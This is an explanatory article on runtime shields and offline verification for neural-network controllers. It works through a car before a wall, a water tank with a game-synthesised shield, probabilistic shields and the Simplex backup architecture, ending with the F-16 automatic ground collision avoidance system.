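# Runtime Shields and Verified Policies: When a Certified Safe Region Makes a Shield Unnecessary

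## What a shield does, what a proof covers, and when the proof makes the shield redundant

Runtime shielding and offline verification are two ways of keeping a learned controller safe. Engineers train neural networks to steer cars, robots and aircraft because training can find behaviour that nobody knows how to program by hand. But training rewards good average results, and a controller that achieves them can still crash in a few situations. A shield checks each command while the machine runs and replaces the unsafe ones. Offline verification takes place before deployment and relies on a mathematical proof about the network's commands.

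The shield takes computing time at every step, and its substitute command may serve the task badly. The proof takes no computing time once the machine is running, but it may be infeasible for a large network, and it often holds for only some situations. A proof that the network never issues an unsafe command would make the shield redundant, though it is not obvious exactly what such a proof has to establish.

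### States, actions and shields

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that matter about it at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. An *action* is the command given to the system at that moment. The *policy*, or controller, is the rule that maps the state to an action, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. The action and the system's physics determine the next state, and the cycle repeats, often many times a second. The simplest safety requirement is that the system never leave a specified *safe set* of states.

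Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) point out in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* that a car one metre from a wall is harmless when parked but deadly at speed. A shield therefore can't judge safety from position alone. Even if the state includes speed, a shield that acts only at the edge of the safe set acts too late, because by then a fast car can no longer brake in time to avoid the wall. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, therefore sorts states into unsafe ones (the crash itself), dangerous ones (no crash yet, but the surroundings can force one whatever the controller does) and safe ones. An action counts as safe only if the system can stay in safe states from then on.

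*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and systems that act in the physical world, describes a shield, or safety filter, as a monitor that judges each proposed command and a mechanism that replaces rejected commands. Some shields substitute a safe action close to the rejected one. Others hand control to a *backup controller*, a simple controller that engineers have verified in advance. Pre-shields give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, so nothing needs replacing. Ideally, every shield interferes as little as possible, which for Cano and colleagues means blocking an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

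The monitor needs a test that runs quickly. One way to build it is to derive a *monitor formula* from a *control envelope*, a proved description of all the actions that keep the system safe from a given state. The monitor formula is a condition on state and action that is true only for allowed actions. The shield evaluates the formula for the current state and the proposed action, and allows the action if the formula is true.

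An *activation* is a step at which the system consults the shield, and an *intervention* is a step at which the shield changes the action. The computing time a shield adds depends on the number of activations. In the robot experiments that Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) report in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the shield ran at every step and mostly left the action unchanged, but the checks still took computing time. The usual measure is *overhead*, the running time with the shield divided by the running time of the policy alone.

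*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) notes that a shield's guarantee lasts only while the shield is in use, so switching it off to save that overhead also gives up the guarantee. According to the *Communications* overview, an agent that never attempts an unsafe action behaves the same with or without a shield. The shield is unnecessary for such an agent, but testing cannot establish before deployment that an agent is of this kind, because a test run visits only a sample of the states.

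### The verification query

Offline verification covers every state in a region at once. A verifier (the program that does the work) takes a network N, a region P of inputs and a set Q of forbidden outputs, and it decides a single question:

> Is there an input x in P such that N(x) is in Q?

Corsi, Amir and colleagues use this form, as does most of the field. SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and UNSAT means that none does. Newcomers tend to read these answers backwards, because Q describes the *bad* behaviour and so UNSAT is the proof of safety.

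Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) give an example in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. A robot navigates with lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and its network scores three actions: forward, left and right. An obstacle stands directly ahead. P contains every lidar reading within sensor noise of that situation, and Q contains every output in which "forward" has the top score. If the result is SAT, the verifier can return a specific reading at which the robot would drive into the obstacle. If the result is UNSAT, none of the infinitely many readings in P would make the robot do so.

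A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies an unsafe policy as safe, and *complete* if it always reaches a correct verdict given enough time. Soundness matters far more for anyone hoping to remove a shield. The scoring of the field's annual contest also favors soundness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool gained 10 points for a correct answer, gained none for "unknown" and lost 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to produce the input that caused it. This rule is fair because anyone can check the violation by running the network on that input.

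Finding the answer is hard because the number of possible cases doubles with each unit in the network. Most networks that verifiers handle consist of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore has two modes, on and off, and is linear in each. If the mode of every unit is fixed, the whole network is linear, and the query becomes a linear program, which computers can solve fast, as long as P and Q are given by linear inequalities. But ten units have 1,024 combinations of modes, and 300 units have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

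The query is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Katz and colleagues announced this in 2017, but their proof had gaps. It relied on guessing a bad input and checking it, without showing that a bad input short enough to write down must exist. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the argument by guessing the modes of the units instead, then using the linear program to check whether a bad input exists for those modes. They also fixed the hardness part of the proof, which encodes a known hard logic puzzle as a network, and showed that the query stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

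The query can also be hard for narrow networks. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), it is NP-complete for deep networks four units wide, even when the input is a single number between 0 and 1. It is easy at width one, but those networks can only compute functions that never switch between increasing and decreasing. The NP-completeness result concerns finding a bad input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies the problem of showing that every input is good as coNP-complete, also at width four.

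Practical tools do better than these worst cases might suggest. Many of them take a box of inputs and compute, layer by layer, a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from that box. If the set misses Q, the property holds on the entire box. If it overlaps Q, either a real violation exists or the estimate was too loose, so the tool splits the box and checks each piece. α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2025 competition, combines this bounding and splitting. Network size remains the limit. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) reports that every existing verifier falls far short of the scale of modern foundation models, the large pretrained networks now common in robotics.

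Splitting also lets a verifier map all the bad inputs instead of stopping at the first. Marzari and colleagues define this set as every x in P whose output lies in Q. Computing it exactly is harder than checking whether any bad input exists, and at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, so most tools approximate it. A *counterexample region* is a set of states in which the verifier has found violations. A *certified region* is a set of states in which every action the policy chooses provably meets the specification. A policy that violates the specification somewhere in its operating range can still have a large certified region.

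### One decision or the whole run

The lidar proof covers one decision. It rules out driving forward into the obstacle but doesn't cover what happens after the robot turns left. Marzari and colleagues call this *step-wise verification*, and others call it open-loop verification. The verifier analyses a single evaluation of the policy and ignores where the action leads. Once P and Q are written down, this method needs no model of the physics, and it has the most mature tools.

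*Closed-loop verification*, which the survey calls multi-step, covers the policy and the physical system together over time. For the same robot, the property is that it never collides, whichever state in a given set it starts from. This is what people usually mean by "safe". Proving it requires a model of how actions change the state, and the verifier must track how each decision affects the next. A policy can pass a local check at every step and still reach an unsafe state, because small errors accumulate or its actions lead to states the local checks didn't cover.

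The common method computes the set of states that the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on, rounding each set outwards to keep the calculation manageable. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a verified drug-dosing system, explains that the resulting errors compound from step to step, which limits such tools to a finite time horizon. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) criticize these horizons for lasting seconds rather than minutes or hours. That is too short for a system such as cruise control, which needs a guarantee that covers the whole trip.

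Better engineering can extend the horizon, but there is also a theoretical limit. *Iterated Narrow Networks* covers networks that receive their own output as the next input, in effect a closed loop with the simplest possible physics. Estimating the worst output over a run, even roughly, is NP-hard when the time bound is short, much harder when the bound can be astronomically large, and undecidable when there is no bound, meaning that no algorithm can get every case right, however long it runs. So no general-purpose tool can prove safety over unlimited time for every system, and such proofs have to exploit some structure in the particular system.

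Researchers have mostly treated verifying a neural network in isolation and verifying it in a closed loop as separate problems, with a competition for each. Sasaki and colleagues (2026), reporting on the closed-loop competition, describe it as complementary to VNN-COMP, which covers only networks in isolation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attempts to solve both problems with one method.

Proofs over unlimited time nearly always rely on a *forward invariant* set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, as long as it is controlled by the given policy. If such a set lies within the safe set, every run that starts in it stays safe forever, and there is no need to follow the run step by step. One can look for such a set with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory, or derive it from a control envelope.

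### When the shield never intervenes

Take a policy, a monitor formula and a set R of states, and suppose two things:

1. In every state in R, the policy's action passes the monitor formula.
2. R is forward invariant under the policy.

Then a shield that enforces the formula never intervenes on a run that starts in R. The proof is by induction. The run starts in R, so by condition 1 the first action passes and the shield doesn't change it. The system moves as it would under the bare policy, so by condition 2 it stays in R. The same argument applies to every later step. The shielded and unshielded runs are therefore identical, and any safety the shield guaranteed holds without it. If wind or other disturbances can affect the system, condition 2 has to hold for every disturbance the model allows.

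The reverse is also true. If the shield never intervenes in any run from some starting state, then a set that meets both conditions exists, even if no one has found it. One such set consists of all the states those runs can visit, because the shield allows the policy's action in each of them and no run leaves the set.

Condition 1 is a step-wise property, and a neural network verifier can check it with P set to R and Q set to the actions that fail the formula. Condition 2 concerns the closed loop, and it sometimes follows from condition 1. A good control envelope comes with a set of states I such that every allowed action taken in I leads back into I. If the policy passes the formula on *all* of I, its actions keep the system in I, so condition 2 holds. A step-wise proof can therefore yield safety for unlimited time, a result that Teuber and colleagues established in full logical form. If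 the policy passes on only part of I, condition 2 does not automatically follow, because the next state is certainly in I but may lie outside the certified part.

An idle shield is slightly different from an unnecessary one, though. Many shields judge an action by whether the backup controller could still rescue the system afterwards. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that such a shield may override a policy that would have stayed safe by itself. If somebody had proved the policy safe another way, one could remove that shield without losing safety, even though it does intervene. A forward invariant set inside the safe set is enough for safety alone. The two conditions together also guarantee that removing the shield changes nothing.

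### A car that must not reach zero

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) introduces its methods with a deliberately simple car. The car sits on a line at position p and has to keep p above zero, as if there were a wall at 0. Once per second the controller sets the velocity v, which takes effect immediately. After that second the car is at p + v, so the monitor formula is p + v > 0. The car moves steadily in between, so if it is in front of the wall at the start and end of the second, it is in front of it throughout. Standing still is always allowed, and every allowed action leaves p positive, so the set I is all positive positions.

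Suppose first that the policy is v = −0.5p, which closes half the remaining distance each second, so the next position is 0.5p. If P is "p is positive" and Q is "p + v is zero or less", a bad input would be a positive p for which 0.5p is zero or less. No such p exists, so the answer is UNSAT on all of I, and both conditions hold. From p = 1, the car moves to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, getting closer to the wall without ever touching it, so a shield would never intervene.

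A slightly more aggressive policy, v = −(0.2 + 0.5p), gives a next position of 0.5p − 0.2, which is positive only when p is greater than 0.4. The verifier returns SAT over all positive p but UNSAT over p > 0.4, so everything beyond 0.4 is a step-wise certified region. This region is infinitely long, and only a strip 0.4 wide next to the wall lacks a certificate.

The car starts at p = 1, well inside the certified region. The policy outputs v = −0.7, which is allowed, and the car moves to 0.3. There the policy outputs v = −0.35, and without a shield the car ends up at −0.05, on the wrong side of the wall. Every decision in the certified region was safe, but the region isn't forward invariant, and the car left it after one step.

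Starting the car farther away only delays the failure. Under this policy, p + 0.4 halves every second, so p eventually drops to 0.4 or below from any starting point. From p = 100, the first seven decisions pass and the eighth, at a position of about 0.38, fails. No part of the certified region is forward invariant, and the shield is not redundant from any starting point. It has to be on whenever the car is at 0.4 or closer.

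A third policy, v = 0.5(p − 1), falls between these two. It drives away from the wall when p is above 1 and towards it when p is below 1. The next position is 1.5p − 0.5, so the step-wise certified region is every position beyond one third. A car that starts at 1 or further out never comes closer than 1, so that part of the region is forward invariant and the shield is redundant there for good. A car that starts at 0.9 is also in the certified region, but it goes to 0.85, 0.775, 0.66, 0.49 and 0.24, and its next move would take it through the wall.

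There are three possible arrangements for a real controller. The first is to run the shield everywhere, which is necessary when nobody has verified the policy or when the verifier could not certify anything.

The system can use the shield in only part of the space. For the second car, it skips the shield when p is above 0.4 and consults it otherwise. This is sound because a certified action always leaves the car at a positive position, where the shield still has a safe action available. How much this saves depends on where the car spends its time, as Corsi, Kim and Fox also point out for robots. If the shield replaces unsafe actions with standing still, the second car stops at 0.3 and stays there. The policy then outputs −0.35 every second and the shield overrides it every time, even though the certified region is infinitely long.

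A car can also run without a shield. The first car can do this safely from any position in front of the wall, and the third can if someone can guarantee that it starts at 1 or beyond.

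## A water tank with a shield computed from a safety game

The shield for the car in front of the wall needs only one inequality, p + v > 0, which is easy to find by hand. Finding a shield is harder when a command commits the system for several seconds. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues show how to compute one automatically from a written rule and a rough model of the system. They designed the method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. The agent tries bad actions as it learns, so the shield has to work from the first step of training.

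The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent controls the inflow valve, which lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open and nothing when closed. It can't control the outflow, which is between 0 and 1 litre per second. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the designers don't know, so the agent has to learn it. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

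### The rule and the model

Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of time steps. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". G(level > 0) and G(level < 100) take care of the water level. The valve needs one formula for closing and one for opening. The one for closing is:

> G( (open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close) )

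If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. These requirements are all *safety properties*, meaning any violation shows up after finitely many steps. A standard translation turns them into an automaton that follows the run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks one of them.

The model is a second automaton that describes what the tank can do. It includes the flow limits but omits the heater, because energy use does not affect safety. It also has no probabilities, so any outflow between 0 and 1 litre is possible in any second. The model may allow behaviour that the real tank never shows, but it must include everything the real tank can do.

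### Solving the game

The algorithm combines the two automata into a game. The environment player picks what the water does, within the limits of the model, and the system player picks the valve setting. The system loses if the run ever breaks the rule.

The tank's game has 602 states, which matches 100 levels times six valve phases, plus an error state and a "paradise" state. The game enters the paradise state if the tank does something the model excludes, such as filling at 5 litres per second. This counts as a win for the system, because the shield only has to work where the model is right.

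To find the safe states, the algorithm works backwards from the error state. It marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, whatever the system does, and it repeats this until it finds no more. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the time this takes grows only linearly with the size of the game. Near the bottom of the tank, counting in whole litres, the marking goes like this:

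1. Level 0 is an error.
2. At level 1, with the valve locked shut for one more second, a litre may flow out and the system has no other move. The state is lost.
3. At level 2, with the valve locked shut for two more seconds, the environment can bring about the situation in step 2. This state is lost too.
4. At level 3, with the valve open and free to switch, closing it could lead to the situation in step 3. But the system can leave the valve open, and then at least as much water flows in as out. The state is safe, and only the action "close" is forbidden.

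At the top, the same reasoning forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. From 94, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could bring the level to 100. Only a few states are lost, all of them with the valve locked in the wrong position near the top or bottom. The remaining states form the *winning region*, and the shield is a table of the actions that are certain to keep the game inside it:

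| Valve | Level in litres | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, free to switch | 1 | open |
| Closed, free to switch | 2 to 93 | open, stay closed |
| Closed, free to switch | 94 to 99 | stay closed |
| Open, free to switch | 1 to 3 | stay open |
| Open, free to switch | 4 to 97 | close, stay open |
| Open, free to switch | 98 or 99 | close |
| Switched less than three seconds ago | any in the winning region | keep the setting |

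Alshiekh and colleagues report the limits of 4 and 93 litres, and the other rows follow from the same flow rates. If the valve had to keep its setting for five seconds, the limits would be 6 and 89, and the designers would only have to change the formula and rerun the algorithm.

### One proof for every policy

Computing this table is an offline proof of safety. Every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to another state in the region, whatever the water does. By induction, a run that starts in the region and uses only allowed actions never breaks the rule. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds for a trained network, a random one and an agent that changes its policy after every step.

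Policy verification certifies one policy and must be repeated when the network changes. *Shield synthesis* (the computation of a shield from a rule and a model) certifies a set of allowed actions for every policy. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) notes that one shield can serve many variants of a network, needs no access to the network's internals and usually takes less computation than verifying the network. But the synthesis proof doesn't show that any particular policy takes only the allowed actions, so something has to enforce this at runtime.

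A proof about the policy can close that gap. The winning region corresponds to the set I from the previous section, and the table corresponds to the monitor formula. The shield is redundant if the policy picks only allowed actions in every state it can reach. Because there are only 602 states, a computer can check this by going through the table.

A policy that opens the valve below 20 litres, closes it above 80 and otherwise leaves it alone picks a forbidden action in some winning states. At 10 litres, one second after the valve closed, it would open the valve again and break the three-second rule. But a run that starts at 50 litres, with a valve that hasn't moved for a while, never reaches such a state. The level stays between 19 and 82 litres, and at least 30 seconds pass between switches, so the shield never intervenes. A policy that opens the valve below 50 litres and closes it otherwise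 would also keep the tank from overflowing or running dry, but it might reverse the valve after a single second, so it still needs the shield.

### Before or after the policy

Alshiekh and colleagues use the table either as a pre-shield, which machine-learning researchers call action masking, or as a *post-shield*, which replaces a forbidden action after the policy has chosen it. With a post-shield, the policy can also rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

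Masking leaves the final choice to the policy, but the learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared the options on benchmarks and found that replacing unsafe actions gave better results than masking them or projecting them onto the set of safe actions.

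When the shield replaces an action during training, it is unclear what the agent should learn about the action it proposed. Suppose the agent proposes "close" and the shield opens the valve instead. The agent credits the resulting reward to "open". The designers can either penalize "close" or give it the same reward. Neither choice guarantees that the final policy will never propose an unsafe action, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the post-shield on after training. A later section covers what happens when designers remove it.

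Both kinds of shield interfere as little as the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any blocked action, an environment that fits the model and everything the agent has observed so far, but where the action leads to a violation with some probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. The shield may still block actions that are safe in the real environment. If nobody draws hot water for the next three seconds, closing the valve at 3 litres does no harm, but the shield blocks it because someone could draw water under the model. A more precise model would lead to fewer interventions.

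### What the experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues tested the method on the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game *Seaquest*. On a desktop computer, shield synthesis took less than a second for the tank, 0.6 and 2 seconds for the grid worlds and 2 seconds for the car. In the tank experiment, agents learned an optimal policy with or without a shield, but they learned it much sooner with one.

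In the smaller, 9-by-9 grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. An unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, but an agent that submitted three ranked actions to a post-shield did. In the larger, 15-by-9 grid world, which had a moving opponent, only an agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties for corrections found the best path.

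The car had to drive clockwise around a block, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster.

In *Seaquest*, the agent steers a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out. It must not surface while it has enough oxygen but no rescued divers on board. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's performance unchanged.

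The grid worlds had no crashes, as expected, because their shields used exact models and the proof had already ruled crashes out. The experiments are more informative about learning, which the shield mostly helped and never hurt. In *Seaquest*, the network worked from screen images, but the result also depended on the shield reading depth, oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator, which a real submarine would not have.

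### The model and its size

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model. They consider this unavoidable, since a shield can't determine which actions are unsafe in which states without one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle.

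Writing the model also takes expertise that many machine-learning engineers lack. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pranger and Könighofer present software that generates the model automatically for a family of small grid worlds called MiniGridSafe. It builds the model from the environment's definition, so the two match by construction. A Python library called TempestPy then computes the shield. For other environments, users still have to supply the model.

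Models also grow quickly when several tanks share a pump, because engineers can't treat the tanks separately. Two tanks have about 360,000 combined states, three have 216 million and four have 130 billion. The best current methods handle models with billions of states, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but real applications may need far more. TempestPy lists every state explicitly, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces.

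It helps to leave out everything irrelevant to safety, such as the tank's heater. A designer can also skip the full table and have the system analyse only the next few steps as it runs. But Könighofer and colleagues point out that this analysis has no guaranteed time limit, so it suits systems that can safely pause for an answer. They also note that for systems with continuous states, computing a shield that blocks no more than necessary is undecidable in general. Designers of such shields have to restrict themselves to simpler physics or accept blocking more than necessary.

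### Allowing some risk

The tank's shield treats everything the model permits as if it will happen. If a drone flies in gusty wind, this may rule out every useful route, or every route altogether. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore introduced shields for *Markov decision processes*, models that give a probability for each possible result of an action. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of taking action a in state s as

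> risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from s′. In other words, it is the probability of a violation if the agent takes this action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if the risk is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky ones.

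*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment with a simulated delivery drone that wind pushed off course with a probability of 5%. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. At 0, the drone took a long detour around a building and earned less reward. At 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. It learned faster and earned more reward at these two thresholds than at 0 or with no shield, but violations during training became more frequent as the threshold rose.

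Pranger and Könighofer tested both kinds of shield in MiniGridSafe. On a slippery cliff above lava, where the agent slipped sideways with probability 0.1, they used thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times, while the unshielded agents did reasonably well at the task but kept falling in throughout training. In another grid, an adversary patrolled a fixed route, and the shield used a threshold of 0. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The adversary repeatedly caught the unshielded agent, whose reward stayed low.

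A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of the whole run, however, because nothing forces the agent to act safely afterwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with an agent that can gamble in each of four successive states. Each gamble ends in disaster with probability 0.1, and the threshold is also 0.1. The shield allows every gamble because the agent could always act safely from then on. An agent that gambles all four times has a 34% chance of disaster.

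*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can fully solve this problem. For example, a coin flip might take the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, where the permitted risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, whichever room it is, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to end in disaster. The shield observes only the room the agent is in, so it must either allow the fatal action in both rooms, which isn't safe, or block it in at least one, which interferes with a policy that met the limit. The paper constructs such a case for every permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1.

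If no risk is allowed, the tank's shield never overrides a policy that is safe under the model, but if some risk is allowed, a shield that guarantees the risk limit may keep overriding a policy that already meets it. A proof that the policy meets the limit could justify removing the shield, because the proof covers both rooms at once.

Heck and colleagues also construct shields that guarantee the risk stays within the limit and block less than the zero-risk shield. They start from the zero-risk shield and go through a log of the agent's choices, allowing each one only if the worst policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. They tested this on a drone-delivery model with 1,859 states and a permitted risk of 0.2, using an agent that ignored safety and reached a bad state with probability 0.24. The zero-risk shield removed the risk but allowed only 21% of the agent's actions.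 A shield with a threshold on each action allowed every action and left the risk at 0.24. The shield built from the log allowed 66% and reduced the risk to exactly 0.2.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gets around the impossibility result by requiring the agent to divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states each time it chooses an action. In the coin example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5, and before the flip it could assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. The average is still 0.5, so the shield accepts this split and later allows the fatal action only in the left room. The split in effect gives the shield the agent's plan for the room it won't visit, which the ordinary shield lacked.

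Their method also works when the probabilities in the model are unknown. It estimates a range for each probability from sampled transitions and computes the shield for the worst case within those ranges. In their experiments, they took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The risk stays within the limit if the ranges contain all the true probabilities, which they do with an overall confidence of 95%.

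With few samples, the ranges were wide, and the shields were overly cautious or impossible to construct. Shields that used the single most likely estimate of each probability often earned good rewards, but they frequently missed the required safety level when samples were scarce. Each measurement used only 15 test episodes, too few to estimate small risks precisely, so the main support for the robust shields is the proof.

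More data can't remove every assumption, because an event that never occurs in 20,000 samples may still be possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designers know which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for shields computed from a fixed dataset. With a chosen confidence, these shields allow only actions that are sufficiently safe on the true system. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a learned model, but the agent may reach states where no action is safe enough. There the shield allows only actions close to the safest one available, and the guarantee no longer holds.

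## Aircraft with a verified backup controller

The water tank's shield allows an action if *some* strategy could still keep the tank safe afterwards. This is usually too hard to check for an aircraft, because its position, speed and attitude vary continuously. The *Simplex architecture* instead checks only whether one particular backup controller, which engineers have already verified, could still keep the aircraft safe. Aerospace engineers call this approach *run time assurance*.

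In a Simplex system, the main controller does the normal work and doesn't have to be verified. It may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot. The backup controller is simple, and its job is mainly to keep the system safe. A decision module checks the main controller's command at every step and switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup can't recover. The decision module and the backup together are a shield.

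In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) argue that relying on a verified backup controller puts the verification effort where it is feasible. As with the water tank's shield, one proof covers every main controller, however large. They still want some confidence in the main controller, because the backup is meant for emergencies and performs the aircraft's normal task badly or not at all.

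### The recoverable region

The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe forever. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set R that contains no unsafe states and satisfies

> if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R

where β(s) is the backup's action in state s and f gives the next state. R is therefore forward invariant under the backup. The main controller could still steer out of it, so the decision module allows an action a only if f(s, a) is also in R. A system that starts in R then stays there, by the same induction as for the water tank.

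A car heading towards a wall can leave the recoverable region well before it hits the wall. With a maximum deceleration of b, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², that is 40 metres, so the edge of the recoverable region is 40 metres from the wall.

The decision module must switch controllers before the car reaches that edge. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and at exactly 40 metres it lets the main controller accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next check. A tenth of a second later, the car is 38 metres from the wall, moving at 20.3 m/s, and needs 41.2 metres to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the wall at nearly 6 m/s. To accelerate safely until the next check, the car needs 2 metres for that tenth of a second plus 41.2 for braking, so the module must switch at about 43.2 metres, and earlier still if the brakes respond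 slowly or the distance sensor is imprecise.

A short formula describes the car's recoverable region, but computing the region for a more complicated machine may be impractical. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the decision module can instead simulate the backup controller while the system runs. The simulation only has to reach a *backup set* without a violation on the way. A backup set is a small set of states that engineers have already proved safe for unlimited time, such as a car being stopped or an aircraft circling at a safe height. Shields that run such a simulation for each proposed action are called *model-predictive shields*. Their predictions get less reliable as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer, and a simulation that checks only certain moments could miss a violation between them.

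### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force has used this kind of system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in F-16 fighters since 2014. It is meant to keep pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground when they pass out, lose their orientation or concentrate too hard on a target. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, reports 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, accidents of this kind account for 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths.

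The pilot is the main controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g. The system predicts the path of this manoeuvre from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map. It takes control when the predicted path reaches a safety buffer above the terrain, and returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

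A rough calculation gives the heights involved. Of the 5 g, gravity cancels about 1 g, which leaves 4 g to bend the flight path upwards. At constant speed v, the path is roughly a circular arc with radius v²/(4g), and a dive at angle γ loses a height of

> v²/(4g) · (1 − cos γ)

In a 60-degree dive at 300 metres per second, the aircraft loses about 1,150 metres during the pull-up. It also descends 260 metres for every second it spends rolling or waiting beforehand.

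Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor called "two recover" over the radio three times. Around the third call, Auto GCAS took over, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system was designed first to do no harm, second to avoid interfering with the pilot, and third to prevent collisions. It therefore doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation system, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Because the system doesn't protect the aircraft in these situations, it doesn't provide the unconditional guarantee of the mathematical model.

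The developers worried about false alarms because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They rated the timing and their own anxiety. The developers measured timing as the number of seconds left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They concluded from the pilots' ratings that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds left would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

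In the 60-degree dive above, 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 390 metres of height. A larger margin would protect better against errors in the terrain map but would interrupt more low flying. Pilots can choose between a normal mode and one with smaller buffers for flying close to the ground.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory, working with NASA, completed 103 test flights before handing the system to the fighter programmes. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division also cited at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft when Israel decided to install the system in its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения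 с землей* (2026).

These numbers come from the system's developers, and they don't include false alarms or crashes it failed to prevent. But the Arizona case leaves little doubt that the system can save a pilot. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. This shield can't be proven unnecessary, because nobody can certify that a pilot will stay conscious.

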